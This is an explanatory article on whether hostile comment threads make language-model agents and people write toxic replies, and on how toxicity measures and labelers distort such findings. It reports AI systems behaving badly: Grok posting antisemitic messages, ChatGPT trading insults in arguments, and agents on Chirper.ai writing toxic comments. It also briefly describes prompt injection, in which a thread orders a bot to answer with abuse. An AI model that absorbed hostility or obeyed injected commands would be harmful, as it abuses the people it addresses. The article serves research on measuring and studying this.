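# How hostile threads affect the replies language models write

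## What does it mean for a reply to catch the tone of a thread?

Toxic language is rude, disrespectful or hateful language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. People who read it online sometimes reply with toxic language of their own. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may do the same, because they write by continuing whatever text they receive. Contagion occurs when reading toxic language makes a person or model more likely to write a toxic reply. This has become a practical concern because language models now post in public as agents, which are models set up to read and act on their own. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) counted almost 2.9 million posts between late January and early May 2026 on Moltbook, a social network whose members are all agents.

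In an invented thread (a post and the tree of replies beneath it) on a cooking forum, a woman in Denver posts that her pasta takes longer to cook than it did in Boston. The first commenter calls her an idiot, a second calls the first a moron, and a third calls both of them stupid. A newcomer replies to the third commenter's insult, tagging the forum's agent and politely asking what temperature water boils at in Denver.

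The agent could reply civilly that water boils at about 95 °C at that altitude, because air pressure is lower, and that the pasta will need a few more minutes. A curt reply would be "95 °C. A search would have told you that," and a hostile one would be "95 °C, genius, as anybody who finished school knows." All three give the correct figure, so they would pass a check on accuracy alone, but they differ in register, the tone and style of a text.

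One hostile reply does not establish contagion, since the agent might have written the same thing under a friendly thread. Such replies do occur. On Chirper.ai, another social network of agents, Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, found that most toxic comments came under toxic posts but that a substantial share came under harmless ones. A claim of contagion is therefore a comparison of chances:

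P(toxic reply | thread with the insults) > P(toxic reply | same thread without them)

The question, the model and its instructions have to be the same on both sides.

### From thread to reply

The newcomer sees a web page, but the model receives one long text, called its context, which the surrounding software puts together. The context begins with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which for the cooking forum might tell the model to answer factual questions briefly. The rest contains the thread, any pages the agent has looked up, and any notes it stored earlier.

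How much of the thread an agent receives is a design choice. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received only the parent (the post or comment that a reply answers), the whole branch above them, or every message so far. The choice matters a great deal in the Denver thread, because the parent is the polite question and an agent that receives only the parent gets none of the insults. An agent that receives the branch gets all of them, but its answer would still count as a reply to a non-toxic parent in the reply risk ratio, which sorts replies by the toxicity of their parents.

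Some agents keep a short running summary and read it instead of the full thread, and this summary can also carry tone. Wang and colleagues told their summarizing model to stay under 80 words and to capture the key points and tone of the discussion. One of their example summaries contains no insults but still records the quarrel: "the discussion has become heated, with participants expressing strong disagreement."

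From the context the model produces a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one and adds it to the end of the text, and the calculation runs again with that token included. For a context C and a reply made of tokens x₁ to xₙ:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | C) = P(x₁ | C) × P(x₂ | C, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | C, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

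The insults are part of C, which appears in every factor, so they can shift the odds at every step, including the choice between "because" and "genius" after "95 °C". Each choice also affects the odds of the next. Once the reply contains "genius", a friendly explanation is less likely to follow.

Language models usually choose each token partly by chance. Wang and colleagues drew each token at random from the smallest set of candidates that together held 95% of the probability, and used a "temperature" of 0.8 to favour the likelier ones further. With settings like these, the same thread can get a civil reply on one run and a curt one on the next, so a claim about contagion has to be about how often each kind of reply appears.

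In the first stage of its training, a model learns to predict text, most of it written by people, including their quarrels. Alignment training then makes the model helpful and civil. In one common method, people rank several candidate replies, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training adjusts the language model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the preferred kind of reply more probable. The thread is still part of the model's input, as before, but the model now assigns different probabilities to possible replies.

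Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, see a standing conflict between a model's general training towards restraint and a pull towards the tone of the current conversation, and they consider it hardly solvable. That seems too strong, because under the formula above a civil reply can have a probability close to one after any thread, however nasty. How close training actually gets to that has to be measured.

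Studies of style give a first idea of how strongly a thread influences a reply. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families continue everyday conversations, film scripts and radio interviews. Half of the models had only been trained to predict text, and the other half were the same models after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The models took on the style of the dialogue, often more closely than the human speakers had. The instruction-tuned versions generally matched the style less closely, though they repeated proper names more.

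The tendency also appears in finished products. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) examined real English conversations with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4). It measured how much more likely a reply was to contain a type of word when the message before it did, compared with the replier's usual rate. For small grammatical words, the average increase was 0.068 for ChatGPT and 0.035 for its users. Negations showed the largest increase among these word types, at 0.213 for ChatGPT and 0.081 for users. These are old models, and neither study counted insults, so the results don't show whether models pick up insults too.

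### Toxicity, incivility and negative sentiment

Research on hostile text uses several measures that are easy to confuse. The usual definition of toxicity comes from Perspective, a free toxicity classifier (a program that scores how toxic a text is, usually from 0 to 1) built by Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective API's *How it Works* describes a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service closes after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but much of the existing evidence relies on it.

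In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool and found a problem with its definition of toxicity. Under the definition, a toxic comment is both rude and likely to make someone leave the discussion, but the instructions to the people who labelled the training examples accepted either. The link between toxicity and leaving is also doubtful, since they cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time those people spent there. Perspective also scores each text without the conversation around it. Without that context, "genius" in the hostile Denver reply could pass for praise, and an agent that quotes an insult to object to it could score as toxic.

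Incivility is broader than toxicity and covers any unnecessary disrespect toward a person, the topic or the forum. The curt reply about searching is mildly uncivil, but few people would leave over it. Sentiment is the positive or negative feeling that a text expresses. *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a project on Icelandic blog comments, labels sentiment and toxicity separately. Negative sentiment includes dissatisfaction, criticism, anger and disappointment, while toxicity requires something like insults, aggression or content likely to start a fight. If an agent regretfully tells the woman in Denver that her pasta will come out gummy, its reply is negative in sentiment but still civil.

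Measures of toxicity, incivility and sentiment often give very different results. *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (2025) covers 202 toxic threads on GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code. Annotators labelled only 483 of the 1,025 comments with uncivil features toxic, or 47%. Sentiment is an even worse guide. In the code-review discussions of *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon* (2021), 73% to 77% of the messages scored as negative were uncivil, but one sentiment tool missed up to 91% of the uncivil messages. Toxicity scores are not a good substitute for measures of incivility either. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021), Hede, Agarwal and colleagues judged Perspective inadequate for measuring incivility, partly because it linked incivility with words that merely name a social group. Hartmann and colleagues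 report that, on tweets from members of the US Congress, Perspective's best match with human judgements of incivility was an F1 score of 0.33 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are uncivil with the share of uncivil texts that are flagged.

A finding about one measure of tone therefore leaves the others open. On Moltbook, Ben chaabane and colleagues found that 29.67% of replies to negative parents were negative, compared with 17.37% of replies to neutral parents. More than half of the replies in both groups were neutral, and they conclude that agents mostly neutralize negativity. That is a fair summary of sentiment, although the difference between the two percentages looks like some carry-over. It is very little evidence about toxicity, because a negative reply may be a calm objection and a neutral one may contain a veiled dig.

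*MoltNet* (2026), also about Moltbook, comes closer to the question by separating general negative feeling from open hostility. Most of the hostile comments there got no reply, and the replies they did get were mainly neutral. Coppolillo and colleagues scored toxicity directly on Chirper.ai, counting the top tenth of texts by classifier score as toxic. They found that agents were more likely to write toxic comments after answering toxic posts than after answering harmless ones. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two networks run on different agents and the studies used different measures.

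### Requests, hidden commands and training

If the newcomer had asked the agent for the rudest answer it could give, a hostile reply would be obedience and would not show whether the earlier insults had any effect. Operators can also request hostility. On Chirper.ai, people write a description of each agent's character, and an agent described as a bully may bully in any thread. xAI's chatbot Grok, which posted antisemitic messages on X in July 2025, is a mixed case because its instructions included matching the tone of posts. The experiment by Wang and colleagues separates requested hostility from hostility picked up from the conversation. Each conversation had two versions, with one agent told by its system prompt to be hostile in the first and constructive in the second. The other agents always had a neutral prompt, and the experiment counted only their replies.

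*Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* fed ChatGPT 4.0 five real arguments over parking spaces, turn by turn, and asked it to take part. Desmarais (2026), in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*, describes the task as giving the most plausible response, and the model produced insults and swear words. The most plausible next line in a shouting match is often an insult, so some of this is compliance with the instruction. Some of it may also be contagion from the thread, because the rudeness built up over the exchange while the instruction stayed the same. But plausible replies also get ruder as an argument does, so the set-up cannot separate the two explanations. A cleaner test would give the model a task unrelated to the argument, such as stating the boiling point of water in Denver.

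If the third commenter had added a line ordering any bot in the thread to answer with abuse, and the agent had complied, that would be prompt injection, in which a model treats outside text as an instruction. Wang and colleagues distinguish the effect they study from such attacks because it needs no command. A defence that only stops a model from obeying commands in the thread still leaves the thread in the context, where it can continue to change the probability of each token.

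Training on toxic text can also make a model's replies hostile, even when the thread is friendly. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) studies models that write counterspeech, which is replies that push back against hateful messages. In some configurations, the models were fine-tuned, or trained further on chosen examples, using data that included ordinary Reddit comments and their replies. One of these configurations produced toxic output 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the matching configuration without the Reddit data. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the change is present in every conversation.

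When a reply catches the tone of a hostile thread, the model's parameters don't change, so removing the hostile text from the context also removes its effect. Stored notes complicate this slightly because a summary can bring an earlier quarrel into a new thread, but an operator can delete those notes too.

### Agents that have to read hostile text

Reply bots are the plainest case. They answer posts in public, and each answer becomes part of what the next participant reads.

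Moderation assistants usually produce a label, a forecast or a note to a human moderator rather than a reply. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) tests how well Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B forecast toxicity in GitHub threads from the comments before the first toxic one. An assistant that flags comments already posted also has to read the toxic ones. If their tone affected it, the likely sign would be a slanted summary of one side, which a toxicity classifier might well miss.

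Some agents are built to talk with hostile people. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) examines chatbots, some of them running on versions of GPT-4, that hold conversations with users who post toxic comments. Counterspeech models reply directly to hateful messages. In both jobs the hostile text is the parent itself, so the agent can't answer without receiving it. Customer service agents are in much the same position, since an angry customer may put the complaint and the abuse in one sentence.

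## How is contagion measured, and what distorts the figure?

Public threads record what people and agents wrote, and the simplest way to look for contagion in them is the reply risk ratio (RR). It divides the share of toxic replies under toxic parents by the share under non-toxic parents:

RR = P(reply toxic | parent toxic) / P(reply toxic | parent non-toxic)

At a ratio of 1, toxic replies are equally common under both kinds of parent. Below 1, they are rarer under toxic parents.

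Suppose the cooking forum holds 10,000 replies. Of the 1,000 that answer toxic parent comments, 200 (20%) are toxic. Of the 9,000 that answer non-toxic ones, 800 (8.9%) are toxic. The ratio is 2.25, so a reply is more than twice as likely to be toxic when its parent is, but this doesn't yet show that the parent's toxicity caused the reply's.

### What else produces a high ratio

Now suppose the forum has two boards, one for recipes and one for arguments about tipping, with these invented counts:

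| Board | Toxic replies under toxic parents | Toxic replies under non-toxic parents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping | 180 of 600 (30%) | 420 of 1,400 (30%) | 1.00 |
| Recipes | 20 of 400 (5%) | 380 of 7,600 (5%) | 1.00 |
| Whole forum | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 800 of 9,000 (8.9%) | 2.25 |

The parent's tone makes no difference on either board. The forum's ratio of 2.25 comes entirely from combining a rude board with a polite one, since the tipping board supplies 60% of the toxic parents but only 16% of the non-toxic ones. A community of habitually rude people would inflate the ratio in the same way as a touchy topic.

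Running quarrels also raise the ratio. If two members with an old grudge trade ten insults, the last nine each count as a toxic reply to a toxic parent, although both members may have arrived angry and would have been rude to anyone. Networks of agents have a similar problem. Coppolillo and colleagues found that agents on Chirper.ai wrote toxic comments more often after answering toxic posts, but this could partly reflect agents with a hostile character description seeking out hostile threads.

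Comparing replies under the same article removes some of this distortion. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) measured a ratio of 2.39 on a large archive of news comments and found that differences between articles accounted for 36% of it on a logarithmic scale. The remaining ratio of about 1.75 may still partly reflect quarrels and differences between threads under the same article.

Random assignment addresses all of these explanations. If a coin toss decides who sees toxic comments, the two groups discuss the same topic and have, on average, the same tempers and grudges. Cheng and colleagues used this design with people in a 2017 experiment on trolling.

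Models are easier to test than people because a researcher can run the same conversation twice, once with the toxic message and once without it, as Wang and colleagues did. Earlier quarrels don't affect either run unless the model's stored notes mention them. Deleting the first commenter's insult from the Denver thread would also shorten the thread, so it is better to replace the insult with a civil comment of similar length and content.

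### One set of comments, many ratios

Even with random assignment, researchers must decide which replies count as toxic. Yue and Vance tested how much that decision matters on Civil Comments, an archive of comments from news sites. They used 1.25 million comments in about 271,000 threads, with 980,520 parent-reply pairs. Crowd raters had judged each comment without seeing its parent. Most comments had four raters, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic.

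Seven language models then labelled the comments, though some labelled only a 5% sample. Two were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other five were small or medium-sized open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B, OLMo-2 7B, Granite 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also ran seven older toxicity classifiers, including Detoxify, which was trained on data released by Perspective's maker.

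The table gives some of the results. Depth is the number of reply steps between a comment and the top of its thread, and the slope is the change in the percentage of toxic comments with each step.

| Labeler | Comments flagged | Reply risk ratio | Slope on depth (points per level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, all raters | 7.6% | 2.39 | −0.12 |
| Crowd, one rater per comment | 10.0% | 1.63 | −0.08 |
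| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22.3% | 1.80 | +0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (5% sample) | 27.1% | 1.81 | +1.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, cut-off set near the crowd's rate | 7.5% | 1.80 | −0.04 |
| Detoxify, cut-off 0.6 | 3.8% | 3.44 | −0.04 |
| Detoxify, cut-off set to the crowd's rate | 7.6% | 2.70 | +0.01 |

The threads are the same in every row except Sonnet's, and yet the ratio runs from 1.63 to 3.44.

The drop from 2.39 to 1.63 comes from rating errors, not from how people behave online. A single rater makes more mistakes than a majority, and because toxic comments are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can account for a large share of the comments flagged. At the error rates Yue and Vance report, more than half of the comments flagged by a single rater are non-toxic according to the majority of the other raters. The group of "toxic parents" then consists largely of harmless comments, which draw ordinary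 replies, and this lowers the ratio. With three raters per comment the ratio was 2.10, and a statistical model estimated that it would be 2.82 with an unlimited number of raters.

The ratio also depends on what share of raters must object before a comment counts as toxic. It was 1.96 when the researchers set the threshold at 30% and 3.72 when they set it at 80%. A figure for contagion therefore means little unless the study also states how many people judged each comment and what threshold it used.

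Haiku's ratio is lower for a similar reason, since it flagged almost three times as many comments as the crowd did. When the researchers counted the same number of comments as toxic in the human data, choosing those with the largest shares of toxic votes, the human ratio fell to 1.60, below Haiku's 1.80.

### Models that read "you" as toxic

More surprisingly, the last column of the table shows that toxicity falls very slightly as a thread gets deeper under the crowd's labels, but rises by almost a point per level under Haiku's. That rise adds up to 4.7 points between the top of a thread and the fifth level of replies, so anyone who used Haiku alone would conclude that discussions escalate.

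Yue and Vance traced most of this rise to the word "you". Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you". People say "you" more often the deeper they are in a thread, because they are answering each other. Second-person words appeared in 23% of non-toxic comments at the top of threads and 61% of those six or more levels down.

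To check whether the word "you" was responsible for the false rise, the researchers rewrote every "you" in the 5% sample in the third person and had Haiku label the comments again. This removed two thirds of the false rise. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made the false rise larger, and letting it reason at length before answering made it larger still.

All seven models too often flagged comments containing words like "you". With cut-offs that matched the crowd's rate, their false alarms were 3.3 to 5.1 times as frequent on comments with at least four such words as on comments with none. In the open models this bias had a much smaller effect on the slope, and Gemma's slope was not clearly different from the crowd's.

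The crowd may well be too lenient, and the models may notice some rudeness that it missed. No rater objected to "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child", and Haiku was surely right to. But leniency does not explain why the models' extra flags are more common on comments with second-person words. Even among comments that no rater had given a toxic vote of any kind, Haiku flagged 8% of those without a second-person word and 43% of those with four or more. Raters who saw the parent comments also found no rise with depth.

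In studies of agents, the bias is most serious when different kinds of text are compared. An agent's replies address someone and its opening posts often don't, so a model acting as judge could rate the replies as more toxic only because they say "you" more often. Comparing replies with other replies is safer, provided that the agent says "you" about equally often to hostile and friendly people.

### How errors create a pattern or hide one

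Yue and Vance prove a formula for what a labeler's errors do to any pattern of this kind, such as the slope on depth:

measured slope = (TPR − FPR) × human slope + S_FP + S_TP

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of toxic comments that the labeler flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-toxic comments that it flags. Human annotators decide which comments are toxic. S_FP is the slope that false alarms add when they are more common in some parts of a thread than in others, and S_TP is the corresponding slope for correct flags.

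If the labeler's errors fall evenly across the thread, S_FP and S_TP are about zero. Such errors can only shrink the pattern, as long as the labeler flags toxic comments more often than harmless ones. Haiku flagged 65% of the toxic comments and 19% of the others, so evenly spread errors at those rates would leave less than half of any human slope.

Labeling errors that vary with a comment's position in the thread can create a pattern that isn't real. In an example from the paper, 10% of comments are toxic at every depth, so the human slope is zero. The labeler catches 80% of the toxic comments at every depth, but it also flags 5% of the non-toxic comments at the top level and one percentage point more at each level below. Because 90% of comments are non-toxic, the measured slope is 0.9 × 1, or 0.9 points per level, all of it from false positives (S_FP).

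The formula doesn't apply exactly to the reply risk ratio, which multiplies the labels of two comments, so the researchers shuffled Haiku's flags to separate the same parts. Haiku's evenly spread errors alone would have cut the ratio from 2.39 to about 1.04, almost hiding the contagion. But Haiku also tended to raise false alarms on both a parent and its reply, which brought the ratio back up to 1.80. The final underestimate is modest only because these two large errors partly cancel.

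Checking harmless comments can reveal this clustering. When the crowd considered both comments in a pair non-toxic, Haiku's flags still produced a ratio of 1.83, and Detoxify's at its usual cut-off produced 4.01. Part of that is real, since borderline comments do tend to occur together, and a single human rater's flags gave a ratio of 1.43. But among replies that had received the same votes from at least 20 raters, Haiku was 1.11 times as likely to flag a reply if it had flagged the parent, while a single rater showed no such tendency.

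Researchers usually validate a labeler by measuring its overall agreement with people, which would not catch the problem. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two labelers agree on everything. A labeler with a κ of 0.9, which most researchers would consider very good, could still produce any slope between −1.30 and +1.65 on these comments. Because contagion is a relationship between a parent comment and its reply, a study needs human labels on both. Even with a sampling method designed for the purpose, detecting a model's error in the ratio usually took 8,000 labels or more.

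### Showing the labeler the parent

Giving raters context may not fix such errors. A separate group of raters saw the parent when labeling almost 10,000 of the replies. Their labels gave a ratio of 3.36, compared with 2.48 from the original raters on the same replies. They also called only 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters.

For the models, the effect went the other way. When they were shown the parent, Haiku's ratio on those replies fell from 1.46 to 1.24, Gemma's from 1.67 to 1.28, and Qwen's from 1.70 to 0.98, which indicates no contagion. Yue and Vance attribute part of the fall to contrast. Across the whole archive, Qwen flagged 27% of toxic replies to civil parents but only 17% of toxic replies to toxic ones, as if an insult seemed milder next to another insult. This is a problem for research on agents, where it is natural to give a model the whole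 thread and ask whether the reply was rude. The model may miss toxic replies to toxic parents, which are the replies needed to measure contagion.

### Where contagion is weak or negative

The ratio on news comments doesn't hold in every setting. In Reddit conversations that another team had collected by searching for hateful keywords, the ratio based on human labels was only 1.14. In a similar collection from Gab, a lightly moderated social network, it was 0.69, so a hateful post was less likely than other posts to draw a hateful reply. In a third collection, of Reddit threads labelled for abuse, it was 2.32.

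The two low figures are for hate speech rather than toxicity, which may explain some of the difference. A reply that calls the writer of a racist post a moron is toxic, but it isn't labeled as hate speech. The keyword search also selected unusual conversations, and 43% of all the posts collected from Gab were hateful.

In dialogues between people and chatbots, which are closer to an agent's situation, the ratio for "unsafe" messages was 1.21. That figure combines chatbots' replies to people with people's replies to chatbots, so it doesn't show how strongly either side reacts. When Haiku labelled these dialogues with the previous message in view, the ratio was 0.86, which reverses the finding.

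### Replies that quote an insult

Suppose the agent in the Denver thread writes, "Calling her an idiot was unfair. Water boils at about 95 °C there." A classifier that scores the reply alone may label it toxic because it contains the word "idiot". Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective labels counterspeech as hateful, and they quote a warning in Detoxify's documentation that the tool scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

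A classifier can wrongly flag a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. This error is particularly harmful to a measure of contagion, because an agent can only quote an insult when the parent contains one. Suppose there are 1,000 replies to toxic parents and 1,000 to civil ones, with 20 truly toxic replies in each group. Under the toxic parents, the agent also quotes and condemns an insult in 100 other replies, and the classifier wrongly flags 50 of them. The classifier therefore counts 70 toxic replies against 20, which gives an agent with no contagion a ratio of 3.5 instead of 1. The ratio rises further if the agent condemns quoted insults more often.

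A program can check for quotation by removing the words a reply shares with the thread and scoring the rest, but its result shouldn't be final. The reply "No, you're the idiot" also repeats the parent's insult, and removing the repeated word would erase a real case of contagion. It is safer to send flagged replies that share words with the thread to human raters who can see the parent.

Those raters should also see a random sample of the replies that the classifier passed, under both kinds of parent. A classifier may miss sarcasm such as "95 °C, genius" because it contains no openly hostile word. Such sarcasm is probably more common in hostile threads, so missing it would make contagion look weaker than it is.

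### Comparisons with older studies after Perspective closes

Much of what researchers believe about hostile threads comes from Perspective's toxicity scores. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) used Perspective to score about 500 million comments from eight platforms, counting those above 0.6 as toxic. It found that longer conversations contain a larger share of toxic comments, but that this share stays mostly stable from the beginning of a conversation to the end. This suggests that contentious subjects make threads both long and rude, rather than that length itself makes people ruder.

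Nobody will be able to repeat such a measurement with the same tool once Perspective API has closed. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests from new users in February and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement, according to the API's closure notice. Comparisons over time were already shaky, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which a later version of Perspective labelled 49% fewer prompts as toxic in the same well-known test set.

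A new study with a new labeler could therefore mistake a change in labeler for a change in behaviour. On the news comments, the crowd's labels show toxicity rising by 0.32 points each time an article's comment section doubles in size, while Haiku's labels show a rise of 1.43 points. Researchers who repeated the work of Avalle and colleagues with Haiku might conclude that long discussions had become much more toxic. For contagion, the error could go the other way. Yue and Vance used Detoxify as a stand-in for Perspective, and a change from Detoxify's 3.44 to Haiku's 1.80 would look like a large drop in contagion.

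Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can run a new classifier on the texts that are still available and compare its scores with Perspective's. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that new studies use human labels where possible, or an open classifier identified by its exact version.

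## Do toxic comments make people write toxic replies?

In several experiments, people who read hostile comments wrote more hostile comments than people who read civil ones. *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the best known of these experiments. The researchers recruited 667 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. The participants took a quiz and then joined what they thought was an ordinary online discussion.

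The quiz was meant to change participants' moods. Some got easy questions and others got questions that few people could answer in the five minutes allowed. Everyone then saw their score beside a supposed average of 8 out of 15. Participants averaged 11.2 correct answers on the easy quiz and 1.9 on the hard one. In a questionnaire, those who took the hard quiz reported feeling angrier, more tense and more tired.

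Everyone then read a short article that urged women to vote for Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders, and had to post at least one comment. In some discussions the first three comments were troll posts, one of which called Clinton a "Wall Street sellout". In the others they were harmless. Two experts, who didn't know which group a comment came from, judged whether it was trolling. The table shows the share of participants' posts they judged to be trolling.

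| | Harmless first comments | Troll posts first |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% | 47% |
| Hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

The troll posts therefore raised the share by 12 percentage points after the easy quiz and 19 after the hard one. Trolling became 1.3 to 1.4 times as common in both cases. A bad mood had a slightly larger effect than the troll posts, but it did not clearly make people more susceptible to them.

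The high shares are partly due to a definition of trolling broader than toxicity. It covered posts that were offensive, irrelevant or likely to provoke, and the experts counted as trolling a remark that Ted Cruz had a good chance of becoming president. But irrelevant posts don't explain the whole effect, because the share of negative words in people's comments also roughly doubled after the troll posts.

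Participants could also read what earlier participants in the same discussion had written. Later participants might have seen the three planted posts and several nasty replies to them, so the experiment measures the effect of a hostile thread rather than of the planted posts alone.

### The same pattern on CNN

Cheng and colleagues then looked for the effect in 16.5 million comments posted on CNN's website between December 2012 and August 2013. They counted a comment as trolling if readers had flagged it, usually for abuse. To limit the influence of topic, they compared pairs of discussions on the same subject that started on the same weekday and had the same number of posts. In each pair, readers had flagged the first post of only one discussion.

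They left out everyone who had replied to that first post and everyone whose posts readers had flagged or moderators had deleted in earlier discussions. Readers still flagged 3.1% of the remaining posts in the discussions that began badly, compared with 1.7% in the others. When a discussion began with three flagged posts, the figure was 7.1%. The effect therefore seems to reach people who are not replying to the troll.

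One article may still annoy people more than another on the same subject, so the researchers also compared branches under the same article. Readers flagged 9.6% of later posts in branches that began with a flagged post and 5.9% in branches that didn't, a ratio of about 1.6. Yue and Vance found a similar ratio, about 1.75, within articles on other news sites.

The risk of being flagged rose steeply with the number of flagged posts earlier in the branch. If readers had flagged none of the first four posts, a newcomer who wrote the fifth had a 2% chance of being flagged. The chance was 7% after one flagged post and 49% after four. Contagion probably doesn't explain all of the increase. Four flagged posts in a row often mean that the subject is inflammatory, and a reader who has just scrolled past four insults may also be quicker to flag a fifth post.

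The CNN records contain some evidence that people carry hostility from one discussion to the next. Among users with no earlier flags, those who had taken part in a branch with someone else's flagged post had 2.2% of their next posts elsewhere flagged, compared with 1.7% for similar users from calmer branches. Taking part in a hostile discussion without adding to the hostility therefore has a small lasting effect. Users who had written a flagged post themselves had 4.6% of their next posts flagged, compared with 2.1%, but this effect faded as time passed between posts.

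### Rude threads and rude people

A comment section can be hostile because hostile people are the ones who comment, even if reading toxic comments doesn't make anyone's replies more toxic. Kim, Guess and colleagues (2021), in *The Distorting Prism of Social Media*, studied who comments separately from how exposure to toxic comments affects people. In autumn 2018 they showed three Facebook news posts to each of 2,200 Americans, chosen to resemble the national population, and asked what they would write underneath. They scored the answers for toxicity with Perspective and compared them with the actual comments on those posts.

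The real comments had an average toxicity score of 0.330, compared with 0.186 for those from the public. People who said they commented on politics about once a day or more also wrote slightly more toxic answers in the survey than people who never did. Much of the hostility on Facebook therefore seems to come from who chooses to comment. The gap of 0.144 doesn't measure selection alone, though, because real commenters had often read other people's comments first and survey participants may have been more polite than usual.

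Kim and colleagues decided at random whether a news post appeared with its two most-liked Facebook comments. When those comments were extremely toxic, scoring about 0.9, people who saw them wrote comments with an average toxicity score of 0.33, compared with 0.21 for people who saw the same posts without the comments. The difference is about half a standard deviation. Civil comments made no significant difference.

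The option to reply to comments is unlikely to explain much of the result. People who saw comments could reply to them, while the others could only respond to the article. Replies use the word "you" more often, which some labelers mistake for toxicity, so this difference could have inflated the scores. But people who saw civil comments could reply too, and their scores didn't rise.

The largest effect of exposure (0.12) is almost as large as the gap between Facebook commenters and the public, but few threads have such extreme comments at the top. Likes rose with toxicity up to a score of about 0.53 and then fell, so the most-liked comments are often inflammatory but less often vicious. In an ordinary thread, the toxicity of replies therefore probably depends more on who chooses to comment than on the comments they read.

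The CNN study seems to suggest the opposite. Cheng and colleagues tried to predict which posts readers would flag, using a measure on which 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the preceding posts scored 0.74, while those based on the writer's identity scored 0.66. They conclude that trolling depends more on the situation than on the person. That conclusion is too strong, since the preceding posts also reflect how touchy the subject is, and some of them were by the same writer. A better argument against blaming a few habitual trolls is that 26% of flagged posts came from people with no earlier flags.

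### Why some experiments find no effect

Kim and colleagues list several earlier experiments that did not find contagion. In one, Rösner, Winter and Krämer (2016) found that uncivil comments gave readers more hostile thoughts but did not make their own comments less civil. A study that measures only thoughts or feelings may therefore overstate contagion.

The effect of a rude post also depends on whether the reader agrees with the person who wrote it. In *Incivility Online*, Gervais (2015) showed people uncivil political posts on a message board. Rude posts from people who shared the reader's views made the reader's own comments less civil. Rude posts from the other side caused anger and aversion and made readers less satisfied with the discussion. Both effects appeared mainly when the posts were emotional and overwrought. An experiment that combines allies and opponents could therefore find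 a weak average effect even if rude posts from allies have a strong one. Cheng and colleagues combined them by showing troll posts that attacked Clinton to Democrats, Republicans and moderates.

The task also matters, because some studies measure only what people intend to do. In *What an idiot!*, an experiment with 452 people, readers attributed more aggressive motives to the writers of uncivil comments, which made them judge those writers more harshly. The experiment measured whether people intended to join the discussion, but someone who intends to write an angry reply may never write it.

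Cheng and colleagues required everyone to post, and Kim and colleagues asked even unwilling participants what they would write if they had to. On a real site people can leave, which changes who is left to write. *The Causal Effects of Political Incivility in Social Media Discussions* reports a preregistered experiment, one whose plan the researchers published in advance, in which participants could leave. They used an app with a social media feed where GPT-4 played the other users, and the researchers varied how uncivil the political discussion was.

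People with the uncivil feed felt less comfortable sharing their views and were less likely to comment on political posts, but they wrote more posts of their own. Their writing also contained more profanity and insults. Some of this increase may have come from polite people who stopped writing rather than from anyone becoming ruder. Either change makes the thread more hostile, but it is contagion only if people become ruder.

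Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that exposure to toxic comments had no measurable effect on people's willingness to comment. A whole feed of quarrels may drive people away even if two comments under a news article are too few to do so.

The amount of hostility also differs between experiments. Cheng and colleagues made all three opening comments hostile, and Kim and colleagues found a clear effect only when the top comments were very toxic. A study that places one mildly rude comment among several friendly ones might find no effect, even with the same kind of readers.

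In *Contagion of Offensive Behavior for Transient Interactions in Online Commenting Platforms* (2022), 118 young adults used a simulated comment section. More aggressive comments made them more aggressive, even when they knew the comments were synthetic. Anonymity made no difference, which is surprising because many accounts of online hostility treat it as a main cause.

None of this fully explains the conflicting results. The experiments differ in several ways at once, and some were so small that they could have missed a modest effect by chance.

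### When the reader is the target

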